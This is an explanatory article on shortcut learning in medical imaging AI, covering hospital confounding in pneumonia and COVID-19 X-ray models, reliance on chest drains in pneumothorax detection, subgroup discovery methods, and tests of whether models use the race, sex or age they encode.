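When pneumonia was equally prevalent at the training hospitals, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from those hospitals. As the difference in prevalence grew, its internal AUC rose and the gap between internal and external results widened. This happened whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so the effect was not specific to Mount Sinai's images.

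The experiment is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the three original drops because the researchers deliberately changed the link between hospital and disease. It is less clear how much the shortcut harmed patients elsewhere. The AUC in Indiana was lower for every unbalanced dataset, but the confidence intervals overlap because there were so few pneumonia cases. In the main study, the combined model had the highest AUC in Indiana of the three models, 0.815. Its additional training data may have helped there, even though its internal result was inflated.

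### COVID-19 models trained on separate sources

In many early COVID-19 datasets, the source of an X-ray almost perfectly predicted whether it was labeled positive. Researchers had few X-rays of infected patients, so they often took the positive images from one collection and the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee tested the consequences in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2021.

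Researchers followed the usual approach to building a COVID-19 dataset. They combined a few hundred images from scientific publications and websites, mostly of COVID-19 patients, with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. A model could reach an AUC of almost 1 on this dataset just by recognising which collection an image came from. Joseph Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" in a 2021 article by the University of Washington's Allen School.

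They also built a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain, which they expected to offer fewer shortcuts. Its negative images came from one hospital, and its positive images came from several hospitals at a later time. They trained models on each dataset and tested them on both.

| Training data | AUC on new images from the same sources | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Publications and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
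| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

DeGrave and colleagues describe the first drop as a loss of half the model's performance. The model's advantage over chance (0.5) fell from 0.492 to 0.26, a loss of 47%. The Allen School article says that accuracy fell by half, which is a different claim.

Harder cases in the Valencia data could also explain the drop. Doctors are more likely to publish X-rays that show clear signs of COVID-19, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests and could include infected patients whose lungs looked normal. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison, counting only Valencia patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, and a large gap remained. Using simpler models did not close the gap either.

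Edited images gave more direct evidence. In one negative X-ray, replacing the left–right marker with one from a positive X-ray raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. In another, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the probability from about 0.001% to 0.8%. Changing random patches of the same size almost always had less effect.

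The COVID-19 models probably did little harm to patients. Alex DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was likely to be "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether staff used it for patients or only for research.

In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers suggested that every participating institution should supply both positive and negative images. The pneumonia experiment suggests that the proportion of positive images should also be similar across institutions, because otherwise a model can still benefit from recognising a hospital where the disease is more common.

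In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reported that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed COVID-19 status in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, such as patient positioning.

### What external validation can detect

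A model that recognises only its training hospitals should have an AUC near 0.5 when tested at a single new hospital. But external validation cannot reveal a shortcut that also works at the new hospital, as with the Adelaide detector at Stanford.

DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both of their datasets, so part of the external AUC of 0.76 may have come from positioning rather than signs of disease in the lungs. They conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of COVID-19. This estimate treats the whole drop in external performance as the result of shortcuts, but unfamiliar equipment can also make a model worse at detecting lung disease.

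The result also depends on which hospital the researchers choose. An X-ray beam can pass through the chest from front to back, which is common when a patient is too ill to stand, or from back to front. In Valencia, 58% of the images in the COVID-19 collection were front-to-back, compared with 5% in the negative collection. In the other dataset, the figures were 26% and 40%. A model that learned in Valencia to associate front-to-back images with COVID-19 would do worse on the other dataset, where the association is reversed, but could look excellent at a hospital that X-rayed its COVID-19 patients in bed.

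In the pneumonia study, other shifts could have lowered the external AUCs even if the model had looked only at the lungs. Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two institutions used (an annotation shift). Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients (a population shift).

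Matched test sets avoid some of these problems because they don't require a second hospital. They can detect a shortcut that would work at every hospital, provided someone has recorded the feature it relies on. Badgeley and colleagues note that the largest public radiology datasets lack the details about equipment and hospital processes that matching requires.

### Whether a model may use the hospital

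It might seem legitimate for a model to take the hospital into account, since doctors also consider how common a disease is among their patients. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to do this:

odds after seeing the image = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a finding is in patients with a disease than in those without it. Suppose an X-ray shows a shadow with a likelihood ratio of 5 for pneumonia. If 34.2% of patients at the hospital have pneumonia, the probability that this patient has it is 72%. At a hospital where only 1.2% have it, the probability is about 6%. A model that gave patients with this shadow the same probability at both hospitals would be wrong in at least one of them.

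Knowing the hospital therefore improves predictions when the model is used at hospitals from its training data and the difference in prevalence is real and stable. It can help rank patients from several hospitals on one list. Badgeley and colleagues consider it beneficial for a fully autonomous system to use patient and process information. But knowing the hospital cannot improve the ranking at a single hospital, because every patient there gets the same adjustment. The adjustment has the same effect as changing the operating point, which staff could do themselves.

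The argument fails when the difference in prevalence comes from how researchers assembled or labelled the data. No hospital has only COVID-19 patients, so the early COVID-19 models learned a difference that existed only in their datasets. Even Mount Sinai's 34.2% prevalence partly reflects liberal labelling. A model may also apply the wrong prevalence at a new hospital because the images there happen to resemble Mount Sinai's.

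A model can perform worse for some patients even at the hospitals where it was trained. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) divide patients by whether the hospital alone would give the right answer. In the pneumonia data, the patients for whom it would, whom they would call the shortcut group, are Mount Sinai patients with pneumonia and NIH patients without it. The leftover group, NIH patients with pneumonia and Mount Sinai patients without it, makes up 19% of the total.

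Compton and colleagues trained models for nine chest X-ray labels on data from one hospital, then added data from a second. They measured accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease at each hospital and recorded the lowest of the four results. Adding the second hospital's data lowered this figure in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included patients from the second hospital. In 37 of the 47, accuracy rose for the shortcut group and fell for the leftover group, which would be expected if the models had begun to rely on the hospital.

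Additional data almost always improved results for an enlarged heart but often worsened them for pneumonia, which is harder to recognise on an X-ray. The Mount Sinai fracture model may have relied on other information for the same reason. Making a disease equally common in both hospitals' training data often helped, but in some cases the balanced model did worse than one trained on data from a single hospital.

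A shortcut could cause a model to give a low score to a patient in the leftover group whose pneumonia any radiologist would recognise, because the disease is rare at that hospital. How often this happened is unknown, because the fracture, pneumonia and COVID-19 studies measured average performance and did not report a review of individual errors like the one in Adelaide.

A doctor can also count the same evidence twice when she combines the model's output with what she already knows. Suppose the odds of a hip fracture are 1 to 9 among all patients. Being in the emergency department multiplies them by 4, and the appearance of the bone multiplies them by 3. The correct odds are then 12 to 9, a probability of 57%. If the model has already used the department and the doctor takes its output as evidence from the bone alone, she will multiply by 4 again and get odds of 48 to 9, or 84%.

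Badgeley and colleagues simulated this situation by combining the image model's prediction with the five patient facts as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The loss is small on average, but the doctor can't tell which patients it affects. It would be safer to enter the local prevalence and the patient's circumstances separately, where staff can see and update them.

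### Newer imaging models

Models can still identify where imaging data came from. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained a model that could tell four large public chest X-ray datasets apart with near-perfect accuracy. They included only back-to-front images, so the direction of the beam cannot explain this result. Diagnostic models trained on one dataset did substantially worse on the others. Shortcuts may have contributed to this drop, but so may the labels, which two radiologists often disagreed with.

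Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network that learns general features from many images, often without diagnoses attached. The model converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which developers can use for diagnostic tasks. These embeddings still contain information about the image's source, even when the training images are more varied. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested whether looking up the three most similar embeddings could identify the medical centre a tissue image came from. According to a later summary in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026), all ten models tested strongly represented the centre.

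This information may be present before training. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) found that the site of a brain MRI scan was identifiable even before a foundation model had learned anything from scans. Recorded differences between the patients did not explain this. The images differ between sites, so any network that preserves enough detail to show disease is likely to preserve signs of the scanner too.

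However, a model whose embeddings contain information about an image's source does not necessarily rely on it. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) examined 11 models for images of blood cells. The scanner was easy to identify from every model's embeddings, and classifiers built on those embeddings did much worse on images from other sources. But models whose scanner was easier to identify lost hardly more or less accuracy than the others (correlation −0.09). Identification was near its maximum for all 11 models, though, so this test could hardly have distinguished between them.

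The pathology results come closer to showing that models relied on the hospital, because when the models made errors, they tended to confuse images with similar ones from the same centre. For example, a classifier might confuse two types of tissue because the same laboratory had prepared both slides.

Information about where data came from is difficult to remove. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) found that differences between datasets could outweigh clinical information in embeddings of functional MRI scans, which record brain activity. Statistical correction reduced those differences but did not necessarily make the clinical information clearer.

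## Pneumothorax models that relied on chest drains, and how subgroups are tested

A treatment can also become a shortcut if it shows up on the image. The best-documented example involves pneumothorax, in which air between the lung and the chest wall makes the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues showed in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019; conference version 2020) that a chest X-ray model was much better at detecting pneumothorax in patients who already had a drain.

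Hidden stratification means that one diagnostic label covers clinically distinct groups that the data do not identify. A "pneumothorax" label, for example, covers both treated and untreated patients. A model can do badly in a small group and still have a high average because it does well in the larger ones, so each hidden subgroup needs its own test.

### Results with and without a drain

The model was a public reproduction of CheXNet, a network trained to recognise 14 findings on the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without drains. He then recorded which pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain, so that the team could measure performance separately on images with and without one.

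Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the test with models trained on CheXpert, a Stanford dataset. Two data science students labelled the drains in the images.

| Training data | Test data | AUC, all | AUC, with drain | AUC, without drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | NIH | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert | CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
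| CheXpert | NIH | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that 80% of the pneumothorax images in their test set contained a drain, which does not quite fit their AUCs of 0.87 overall, 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without. If all three AUCs used the same images of patients without pneumothorax, the overall AUC should be the weighted average of the other two, 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.77 = 0.91. On that assumption, an overall AUC of 0.87 implies that about 59% had drains. According to labels used in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026), 63% of the pneumothorax images in the NIH dataset's official test set had drains (1,692 of 2,665). The 80% may therefore describe a different selection of images, but by all three estimates, most pneumothorax images showed a drain.

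### Why the model misses untreated patients

Drains are common in the data because a patient with a collapsed lung may have one X-ray before treatment and several afterwards, while staff check that the lung is expanding again. All of these images can carry the label "pneumothorax", but only the first shows the patient before diagnosis.

A system for detecting pneumothorax is most useful on the first image, before a drain is placed, because untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. A patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and is usually in much less danger. A model that relies on drains therefore performs best on patients for whom detection is least useful.

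Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, tested a public version of CheXNet on 563 X-rays from an emergency department in Munich, none of which showed a drain. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.72, compared with 0.96 for trainee radiologists as a group and 0.84 for trainee doctors from other specialties.

Some of the model's errors on these patients were probably obvious. The readers rated each image on a five-point scale from "no suspicion" to "safe presence", and only 0.71% of their ratings for pneumothorax were in the middle three categories. However, many of the confident ratings must have been for patients without the condition, and the study does not report how readers rated each image that the model got wrong. Senior radiologists also determined the correct answers from the same X-rays, so the trainees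 could not be marked wrong for missing a pneumothorax that the senior radiologists could not see.

### How a shortcut and a distribution shift combine

Suppose that 80% of the pneumothorax patients in a test set have drains. The model detects 95% of the patients with drains and 60% of those without. (All these figures are invented.) Its overall sensitivity is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.76 + 0.12 = 0.88

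A hospital then uses the model only on untreated patients in its emergency department. None of them has a drain, so the model's sensitivity is 60%. It misses 40 of every 100 patients with pneumothorax instead of the 12 the hospital expected, although the model has not changed.

A second invented model ignores drains and detects 80% of pneumothoraces in either group.

| | Sensitivity in the test set | Sensitivity in the emergency department |
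|---|---|---|
| Model that uses drains | 88% | 60% |
| Model that ignores drains | 80% | 80% |

The drop from 88% to 60% requires both the shortcut and the change in patients (the distribution shift). If four out of five patients at the hospital had drains, the first model would still detect 88% overall, although it would miss 40% of the untreated patients. The same change in patients does not harm the second model.

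A developer who compared the two models on the test set would choose the wrong one. External validation might not correct the mistake, because another hospital's archive may also contain mostly treated patients.

### Whether the drain explains the gap

A lower AUC in patients without drains does not by itself prove that a model uses drains. Doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which may be easier to see. The labels could also be less accurate for untreated patients, because software extracted the NIH and CheXpert diagnoses from written reports.

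Rudolph and colleagues addressed both problems with a second set of about 6,250 X-rays of patients lying on their backs. Medical students, supported by a radiology trainee, labelled the images directly and measured the gap between the lung and the chest wall. About 73% of the patients with pneumothorax had drains, and the share was similar for small, medium and large gaps, so size cannot explain much of the difference.

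The researchers then compared untreated patients who had a pneumothorax with patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax, so relying on the drain would give the wrong answer. CheXNet's AUC was between 0.48 and 0.59, depending on the size of the pneumothorax, and only 0.55 for gaps of more than 2 cm. When the presence or absence of a drain matched the diagnosis, the AUC was between 0.80 and 0.88. A model that recognised only drains would have an AUC of 0 in the first comparison and 1 in the second. CheXNet must therefore have used other information too, but in the first comparison the effect of the drains roughly cancelled it out.

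The choice of patients without pneumothorax matters just as much in other studies. Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP, a model that learned from images and medical reports, and found an AUC of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. This small gap does not rule out reliance on drains, because they also divided the patients without pneumothorax by drain. As in the matched hip-fracture tests, the drain then cannot help the model rank patients within each group, so even a model that relied heavily on drains could show no gap.

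The drain labels were also unreliable. For patients without pneumothorax, they came from another model, and three of five images the researchers inspected showed a drain despite a "no drain" label. Other images may have been labeled as showing a drain when there was none, because 46% of the patients without pneumothorax were labeled as having a drain, compared with 13% in Munich, although the two groups may have differed. Pedersen and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which six models of this general type performed better on images with drains.

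### Attempts to reduce the reliance on drains

One remedy is to show the model where the disease is. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, trained models on X-rays in which people had outlined the collapsed part of the lung. When about half of the pneumothorax images had outlines, the AUC was 0.601 without a drain and 0.767 with one. A later model, trained with outlines on all of them, reached 0.831 and 0.892 respectively. It was also trained on images from other hospitals, including the one that supplied the test data, so the outlines may not account for all of the improvement. Several of the researchers worked for Siemens Healthineers, which makes X-ray equipment.

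*Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020), from a team at IBM, describes a different design, in which the software first finds the lungs and then examines the patches most likely to show a pneumothorax. The team reports comparable performance on x-rays with and without drains.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, corrected the trained model's scores without changing the model itself. In their training data, 75% of patients with pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of patients without pneumothorax. A model that reflects these percentages will give a patient with a drain nine times the odds of pneumothorax that it gives an otherwise identical patient without one, because having a drain multiplies the odds by 3 and not having one multiplies them by 1/3.

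Their standard model had an AUC of 0.995 on images where relying on the drain would give the right answer and 0.23 where it would give the wrong one. The researchers recalibrated the scores separately for patients with and without drains, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups, and both AUCs became 0.73. Recalibration cannot change how patients rank within either group, so the model must already have been able to recognise some signs of pneumothorax. However, the test used only 100 images, and the method requires someone or something to identify drains whenever the model is used.

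### Three ways to choose subgroups

Some chest X-ray models perform worse for particular demographic groups, so they need to be tested by patient characteristics such as age and sex. But such tests could easily have missed the problem with drains. Pedersen and colleagues found no notable difference between men and women in the AUC for pneumothorax.

Researchers can also divide cases by clinical features, as the Adelaide team did with displacement. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this schema completion, because an expert adds the categories that the original labels lack. They applied it to an early evaluation of the Adelaide hip-fracture detector. The detector found 98.1% of 643 fractures overall and all but one of the 228 severely displaced ones (99.6%), but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. This approach depends on the expert anticipating which features will matter, and labelling every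 image takes time.

Reviewing a model's errors can also suggest a subgroup, as with the abnormal bones in the Adelaide audit, and is a good way to find a shortcut like the drain. In the invented test set above, 1,000 patients with pneumothorax would include 800 with drains, of whom the model misses 40, and 200 without, of whom it misses 80. Untreated patients would therefore account for two-thirds of the 120 misses, although they make up a fifth of the total. A radiologist who looked through the misses would have a good chance of noticing that most of the patients had no drain.

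The same method is poor at finding rare groups. If only three patients in a test set have a particular feature and the model misses two of them, those two images may not stand out among 120.

### How many patients a subgroup test needs

Even when researchers know which group to test, they may not have enough patients. To estimate sensitivity with a given margin of error, they need approximately

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / d²

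diseased patients, where p is the expected sensitivity, d is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval. For a sensitivity of 90% plus or minus five percentage points, this gives

n = 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.05² = 138.3

which rounds up to 139. Each subgroup needs that many. Halving the margin of error would quadruple the number.

In a screening programme where 1% of people have the disease, a subgroup that makes up 10% of participants contributes one case per 1,000 people screened. The programme would have to screen about 139,000 people to get 139 cases from that subgroup, or about 1.4 million if the subgroup made up 1% of participants.

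Sensitivity depends only on diseased patients, so researchers can reduce the work by taking confirmed cases from an archive. But the archive has to contain enough cases without a drain. If 80% of its pneumothorax images show a drain, researchers would need to check about 695 of them to find 139 without one.

Fewer patients are needed to reveal a large gap than to show that a model works well in a subgroup. If a model detected 18 of 30 untreated pneumothoraces, the exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 41% to 77%. That is too wide for a precise estimate, but it excludes the 95% sensitivity in the invented patients with drains.

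### Why a subgroup result needs confirmation

Testing many subgroups produces false findings. CheXpert Plus, an extended version of the Stanford dataset, records 20 attributes, including sex, age, other diseases and artefacts in the image. If a model performs equally well in every group and a researcher runs one independent test per attribute at the usual 5% threshold, the probability of finding at least one "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

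The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.25%. With this stricter threshold, the researcher will miss more real differences, especially in small groups. The correction also requires knowing how many comparisons someone made, and a radiologist who looks through errors for patterns does not count them.

Picking the worst group also exaggerates how bad it is. If a model's true sensitivity is 90% in each of 20 groups of 50 diseased patients, the lowest measured sensitivity will typically be around 82% by chance. The expected sensitivity in new patients from that group is still 90%. A new test can also examine only that group, which avoids the problem of multiple comparisons.

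The finding about drains passed this kind of test. One radiologist noticed the pattern in the errors of one model, and Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues then looked for that specific difference in another dataset, with different models and with drain labels from different people.

### Searching for hidden subgroups automatically

Because error reviews depend on what an expert happens to notice, researchers have tried to automate the search. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied k-means clustering, which assigns each image to the group with the nearest centre, to the network's internal representations of the pneumothorax images. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a group with many errors and 84% of those in a group with few.

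The method worked less well on a dataset of limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". The model was much worse at recognising worn joints than other abnormalities (an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.91 overall). But worn joints made up 12% of the high-error group and 8% of the low-error group, so an expert comparing the two groups would probably not have noticed the problem.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed a method that later medical studies have adapted. It works in three steps:

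1. A separate model that learned from both images and text converts each image into an embedding.
2. An algorithm sorts the images into groups that have similar embeddings, similar true diagnoses and similar predictions. A setting called γ (gamma) determines how much the diagnoses and predictions count compared with the embeddings. A high value produces groups with more consistent errors, but the images in them may have less in common.
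3. The method compares each group with a list of phrases and picks the one that fits best.

If the second step didn't use predictions, the algorithm might find groups that look different but cause no errors. It also needs the embeddings, because without them it would only separate correct predictions from misses and false alarms.

To score such methods, researchers plant a known weakness in a model. They may make one type of image rare in the training data, give it many wrong labels, or link an irrelevant feature to the diagnosis. They then check the ten images that the method places most confidently in a group. The share that belongs to the group with the planted weakness is called precision-at-10.

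Domino identified the planted group in 36% of 1,235 tests on everyday photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. But in photograph tests involving irrelevant features, it did worse than sorting the images by true label and prediction, which is close to what the radiologist did when he looked through CheXNet's misses. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like theirs can create a false sense of security.

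The scoring is also lenient, because it usually compares every group the method finds with the planted one and keeps the best match. A hospital that does not already know which group to look for would have to examine them all and decide which are meaningful.

### What medical tests in 2025 and 2026 found

Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, planted a shortcut similar to the drain by training pneumothorax models on chest X-rays in which medical devices were linked to the absence of pneumothorax, the reverse of the usual pattern. The planted feature was involved in 47% of the models' errors. Among the ten images that the search method ranked highest, the average share was 57% when the method used only the images and 64% when it also used technical data stored with them. This is a modest improvement, as an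 expert would see about six relevant images in ten instead of five. The method also listed words that were unusually common in each group's reports, and "tube" and "line" appeared consistently, which might help the expert more than the ranking does.

The search worked better when the planted weakness was a shortage of X-rays taken from the side. With technical data alone, its precision-at-10 was 0.91, compared with 0.30 for errors in general. But those data record the direction of the X-ray, so an ordinary subgroup test would have found the same weakness. When the researchers planted wrong labels, only three of the seven versions of the method beat looking at all errors together.

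Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, therefore also applied a simplified version of Domino to unaltered data. This version formed groups without using the true diagnoses, so a hospital could run it before diagnoses are known, but would still need them to measure accuracy. A model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays was about 90% accurate in most groups but less than 60% accurate in some. Dividing the patients by the recorded attributes revealed no group that weak. The weak groups did not correspond to sex, age or ethnicity, and it remains unclear what their members had in common.

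In a dataset of skin lesions, the model was only 5% accurate on one group of 721 harmless lesions and 17 cancers, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 680 of the harmless ones. This low accuracy does not show that the model fails on a particular kind of lesion. The method uses the model's predictions to form groups, so it may simply have collected lesions that the model flagged. When cancer is rare, most flagged lesions are harmless even if a model is good. A more informative test would define the group by the lesions' appearance alone and then compare its false-alarm rate with that of other harmless lesions.

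Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), who work for the company AZmed, avoid this problem in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* by using neither predictions nor embeddings. They measure how much of each image consists of broad areas of light and dark and how much of fine detail, then group images with similar profiles. They argue that embeddings may leave out subtle differences in sharpness or noise, because networks learn to ignore variation that is irrelevant to their task. Networks don't always ignore such variation, since the scanner was easy to identify from the embeddings of blood-cell models.

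The AUC varied more between their groups than between random groups of the same size and proportion of diseased patients, in some cases almost twice as much. This comparison pooled images from four datasets, so some groups may mainly have reflected which dataset an image came from. Images with very unusual profiles often had a lower AUC than the rest, but for some diseases and datasets their AUC was higher. An unusual profile therefore doesn't reliably indicate that the model's answer is wrong, but it is a reason to check the model on similar images with known diagnoses.

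A group defined by its mix of coarse and fine detail also means little to a clinician. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, object that automatically discovered groups may reveal uneven performance without showing clinicians what failed or why. Their method estimates named properties from each image, such as the patient's age group or the image quality, and corrects the estimates using a small set of fully labelled cases. The resulting groups are easy to understand, but the method can only search among properties that someone has listed, so it would find a reliance on chest drains only if drains were on the list.

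## Chest X-ray models that encode race, sex and age

Hospitals usually record a patient's race, sex and age, so it is easier to test whether a model's errors vary with these characteristics than with an unlabelled chest drain. In 2021, Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues tested chest X-ray models for underdiagnosis, in which a model labels a patient who has a disease as "no finding". In three large chest X-ray datasets and a fourth that combined several sources, the models underdiagnosed patients from under-served groups more often. The rates were higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

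One possible explanation is that the models detect which group a patient belongs to and use it as a shortcut. There is good evidence that they can detect the group, but showing that their diagnoses depend on it is much harder.

### What a network can read from an X-ray

In *Reading Race* (2021), Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. Radiologists cannot do this, and nobody had described a reliable sign of race on an X-ray. The researchers used chest X-rays from Boston, Stanford and Emory University in Atlanta, and tested several possible explanations for the networks' performance. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the study in 2022, with Judy Gichoya as first author. This table gives AUCs for identifying Black patients.

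| Information available to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, same institution as in training | 0.97–0.99 |
| Chest X-ray, different institution | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest X-ray with no recorded disease (Boston) | 0.94 |
| Chest X-ray with the brightest areas, such as bone, dimmed | 0.94–0.96 |
| List of the patient's diagnoses, no image | 0.57–0.61 |
| Body mass index, no image | 0.55 |

Differences in disease or body size therefore explain little of the result. A cue specific to one hospital is also an unlikely explanation, because the models did almost as well at other hospitals. The researchers could not trace the information to any one part of the image. When they divided X-rays into nine squares, removing any single square made almost no difference, and most squares were enough on their own for a fairly good prediction. Networks also succeeded on images so heavily filtered that the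 radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

Models can also predict a patient's sex and age from chest X-rays. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) report AUCs of 0.96 to 1.00 for sex in three datasets and 0.72 to 0.95 for whether a patient was above an age cutoff of around 60.

A network that predicts a characteristic may be relying on something related to it. Jabbour and colleagues predicted from X-rays whether patients had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, with an AUC of 0.70. But age alone predicted it equally well, so the network may have estimated age from the bones and learned nothing specific to insurance. Banerjee and colleagues ruled out several such substitutes for race one at a time, but they acknowledge that a combination might still explain their result.

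### Presence, encoding and use

Three claims about a characteristic such as race are easy to confuse, and each needs a different test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The image contains the information. | Train a network to predict race from the image. |
| A diagnostic model encodes it. | Freeze a model trained to detect disease, and train a new final layer to predict race from the model's internal representation of each image. |
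| The diagnosis depends on it. | Change how strongly the model encodes race, and check whether its diagnoses or errors change. |

Banerjee and colleagues ran the first two tests. The new final layer on their frozen disease model identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86, so the model had encoded information related to race without anyone training it to. They conclude that such models are likely to use this information in their decisions, but neither test can show whether they do.

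Suppose a model reduces each X-ray to two numbers, f for the amount of fluid around the lung and a for the patient's apparent age, and calculates its disease score as 3f + 0a. A new final layer could predict the patient's age from a, even though a has no effect on the score. If the formula were 3f + 2a, apparent age would affect the score, but the new layer would predict age just as well.

Ben Glocker and colleagues made this argument in 2023 after studying race and sex in two large chest X-ray datasets. They concluded that retraining a model's final layer cannot establish whether the model uses a characteristic. They also found that part of the performance difference between groups disappeared when they resampled the test patients to make the groups more comparable. Similarly, identifying the scanner from the blood-cell models' embeddings does not establish whether those models used that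 information.

### How shortcut testing works

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues developed a test of whether a model's diagnosis depends on the characteristic it encodes (*Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, 2022). Their main example is a model that detects pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on the NIH chest X-rays, with age as the possible shortcut.

1. **Measure how strongly the model encodes age.** The researchers froze the effusion model and trained a new final layer to predict age. Its average error was 11.9 years. Guessing the average age for every patient gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. The effusion model therefore encoded some information about age, but much less than the images contained.

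2. **Measure how performance varies with age.** Among patients with an effusion, they fitted a curve (a logistic regression) for the probability that the model flagged a patient of a given age. They fitted another for patients without an effusion. The average steepness of the two curves, ignoring direction, is called separation. It is 0 if neither sensitivity nor the false-alarm rate rises or falls steadily with age.

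3. **Train versions that encode age more or less strongly.** Each version has a shared network with two outputs, one for effusion and one for age. During training, the shared network changes in response to

   error signal from effusion + s × error signal from age

A positive s makes the network better at representing age, while a negative s reverses the age signal so that the network learns to discard information about age. The researchers trained five models at each of 25 values of s, for a total of 125.

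4. **Check whether the performance gap changes with the encoding.** If the model uses age as a shortcut, the versions that encode age more strongly should have a larger gap. If the encoding is incidental, the gap should not depend on it. The researchers measured this with a rank correlation, leaving out versions with an AUC below 0.8.

They repeated the test on altered training data. Patients with an effusion were on average about three years older than those without one in the original data, 11.2 years older in a "biased" set, and about the same age in a "balanced" set. They also tested a model for an enlarged heart, with race as the possible shortcut, and one for acne. In this table, a positive correlation means stronger encoding went with a larger gap.

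| Diagnosis and characteristic | Correlation between encoding and gap | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion and age, biased data | 0.67 | less than 0.001 |
| Effusion and age, balanced data | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart and race (Black or White) | 0.47 | less than 0.001 |
| Acne and age | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The biased and balanced effusion data give the clearest evidence that encoding age is different from using it. The researchers compared models that encoded age equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Separation averaged 0.0384 in models trained on the biased data and 0.0016 in those trained on the balanced data. Someone who measured only the encoding would have considered the two groups equally risky.

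Brown and colleagues describe the slope of 0.0384 as a 47% difference in performance per decade of age. The change in sensitivity is smaller than that, because the slope of a logistic regression describes odds rather than probabilities. If sensitivity were 80% at age 30 and changed at this rate, it would be about 85% at 40 and 95% at 70. The model would then miss 20% of effusions at age 30 and about 5% at 70, which is still a serious difference.

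In the enlarged-heart experiment, some versions of the model had a smaller gap between Black and White patients than the original, with the same overall AUC.

### What a negative result means

The acne model encoded age strongly and was much less sensitive in older patients. Acne patients in the data were on average 18.6 years younger than patients without acne, a much larger age difference than in any of the effusion datasets. Brown and colleagues found no clear relationship between how strongly the model encoded age and how much its sensitivity differed by age. They conclude that something other than a shortcut probably caused most of the difference in sensitivity, even though a shortcut had seemed likely.

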